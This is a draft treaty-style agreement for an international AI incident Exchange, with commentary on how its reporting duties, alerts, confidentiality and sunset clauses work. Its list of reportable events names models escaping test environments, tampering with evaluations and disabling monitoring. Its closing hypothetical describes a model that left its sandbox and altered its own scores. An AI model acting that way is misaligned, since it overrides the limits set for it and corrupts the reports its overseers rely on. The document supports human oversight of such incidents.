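Any state may join the Exchange by naming an office that can receive alerts at any hour. Developers of frontier AI may sign a reporting contract but have no vote. A developer under contract shall report within 72 hours of discovering that one of its models has escaped a test environment, tampered with an evaluation, disabled monitoring or helped to cause serious harm. Within 24 hours of a report, the Exchange shall send a short alert to every state. It shall send the full report to members that have accepted its duties of confidentiality. States negotiating a treaty on AI incidents may attend every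 meeting. Members shall not cite the Exchange's definitions as precedents, and a member that joins the treaty may comply with it without breaching this agreement. The governing committee shall dissolve on 31 December 2031, or once a successor open to all states has delivered a monthly test alert to 100 states for six months in a row, whichever comes first. If no successor has met that test by the end date, the two national offices named in the annex shall relay alerts until one does. They may not change the definitions of reportable incidents. Members may continue to exchange full reports by signing individually for two years at a time. Once a successor has met the test and accepted the same duties of confidentiality, the Exchange or the two offices shall give it all reports. Every reporting contract shall permit this transfer.

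Paragraph 1 lets states join by notification, as in the interim appeal arrangement at the WTO, so the founders cannot keep anyone out. The duty to report is set by contract because twelve governments cannot bind a developer in a thirteenth country. Some companies will refuse to sign, but the members can put pressure on them by buying AI services only from companies that do.

Companies will also fear that a report will bring a fine or a lawsuit. Full immunity would let them escape responsibility by reporting first. The contracts could instead bar members from using a report as evidence against the company that sent it, but leave them free to investigate the incident and punish any wrongdoing they find. This would still deter some companies from reporting, but victims could still seek redress.

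The definitions in paragraph 2 describe events and have no capability threshold, so they do not go out of date every few months. New kinds of incident will appear, so the committee should review the list twice a year. Paragraph 3 separates the alert from the report because a detailed account of how a model got past its controls could help someone else do the same. Developers could leave trade secrets out of the full report but would have to describe what they left out, as METR did after Anthropic's redactions.

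The trigger relies on test messages because real incidents may be rare, and a successor could work perfectly for six months with nothing to report. Anyone can count the states that receive a monthly test. The two systems also run side by side during those six months.

Under paragraph 6, the committee closes by default but the alerts continue. Members that want to keep exchanging full reports can do so without unanimity. If each of the twelve independently had a 90 per cent chance of signing, on average about eleven would carry on, and any that did not sign would still receive the alerts.

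The two offices could keep relaying alerts for decades, much as the American seabed mining law outlived its purpose. But they would have no licences to grant, no money to distribute and no power to set standards, so few people would gain from keeping them open.

Suppose a Canadian company finds on a Monday in March 2032 that a model being tested has left its sandbox and altered its own scores. The committee dissolved in December, and a UN system has been sending test alerts for only four months. The company reports on Wednesday to the two national offices, which warn every state by Thursday. Members that have signed for another two years receive the full report, and a regulator in Kenya uses it to check a related model installed by local banks. In May the UN system completes its sixth month and accepts the confidentiality rules. The UN system then receives the Canadian report and all the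 others, and the two offices stop relaying alerts.
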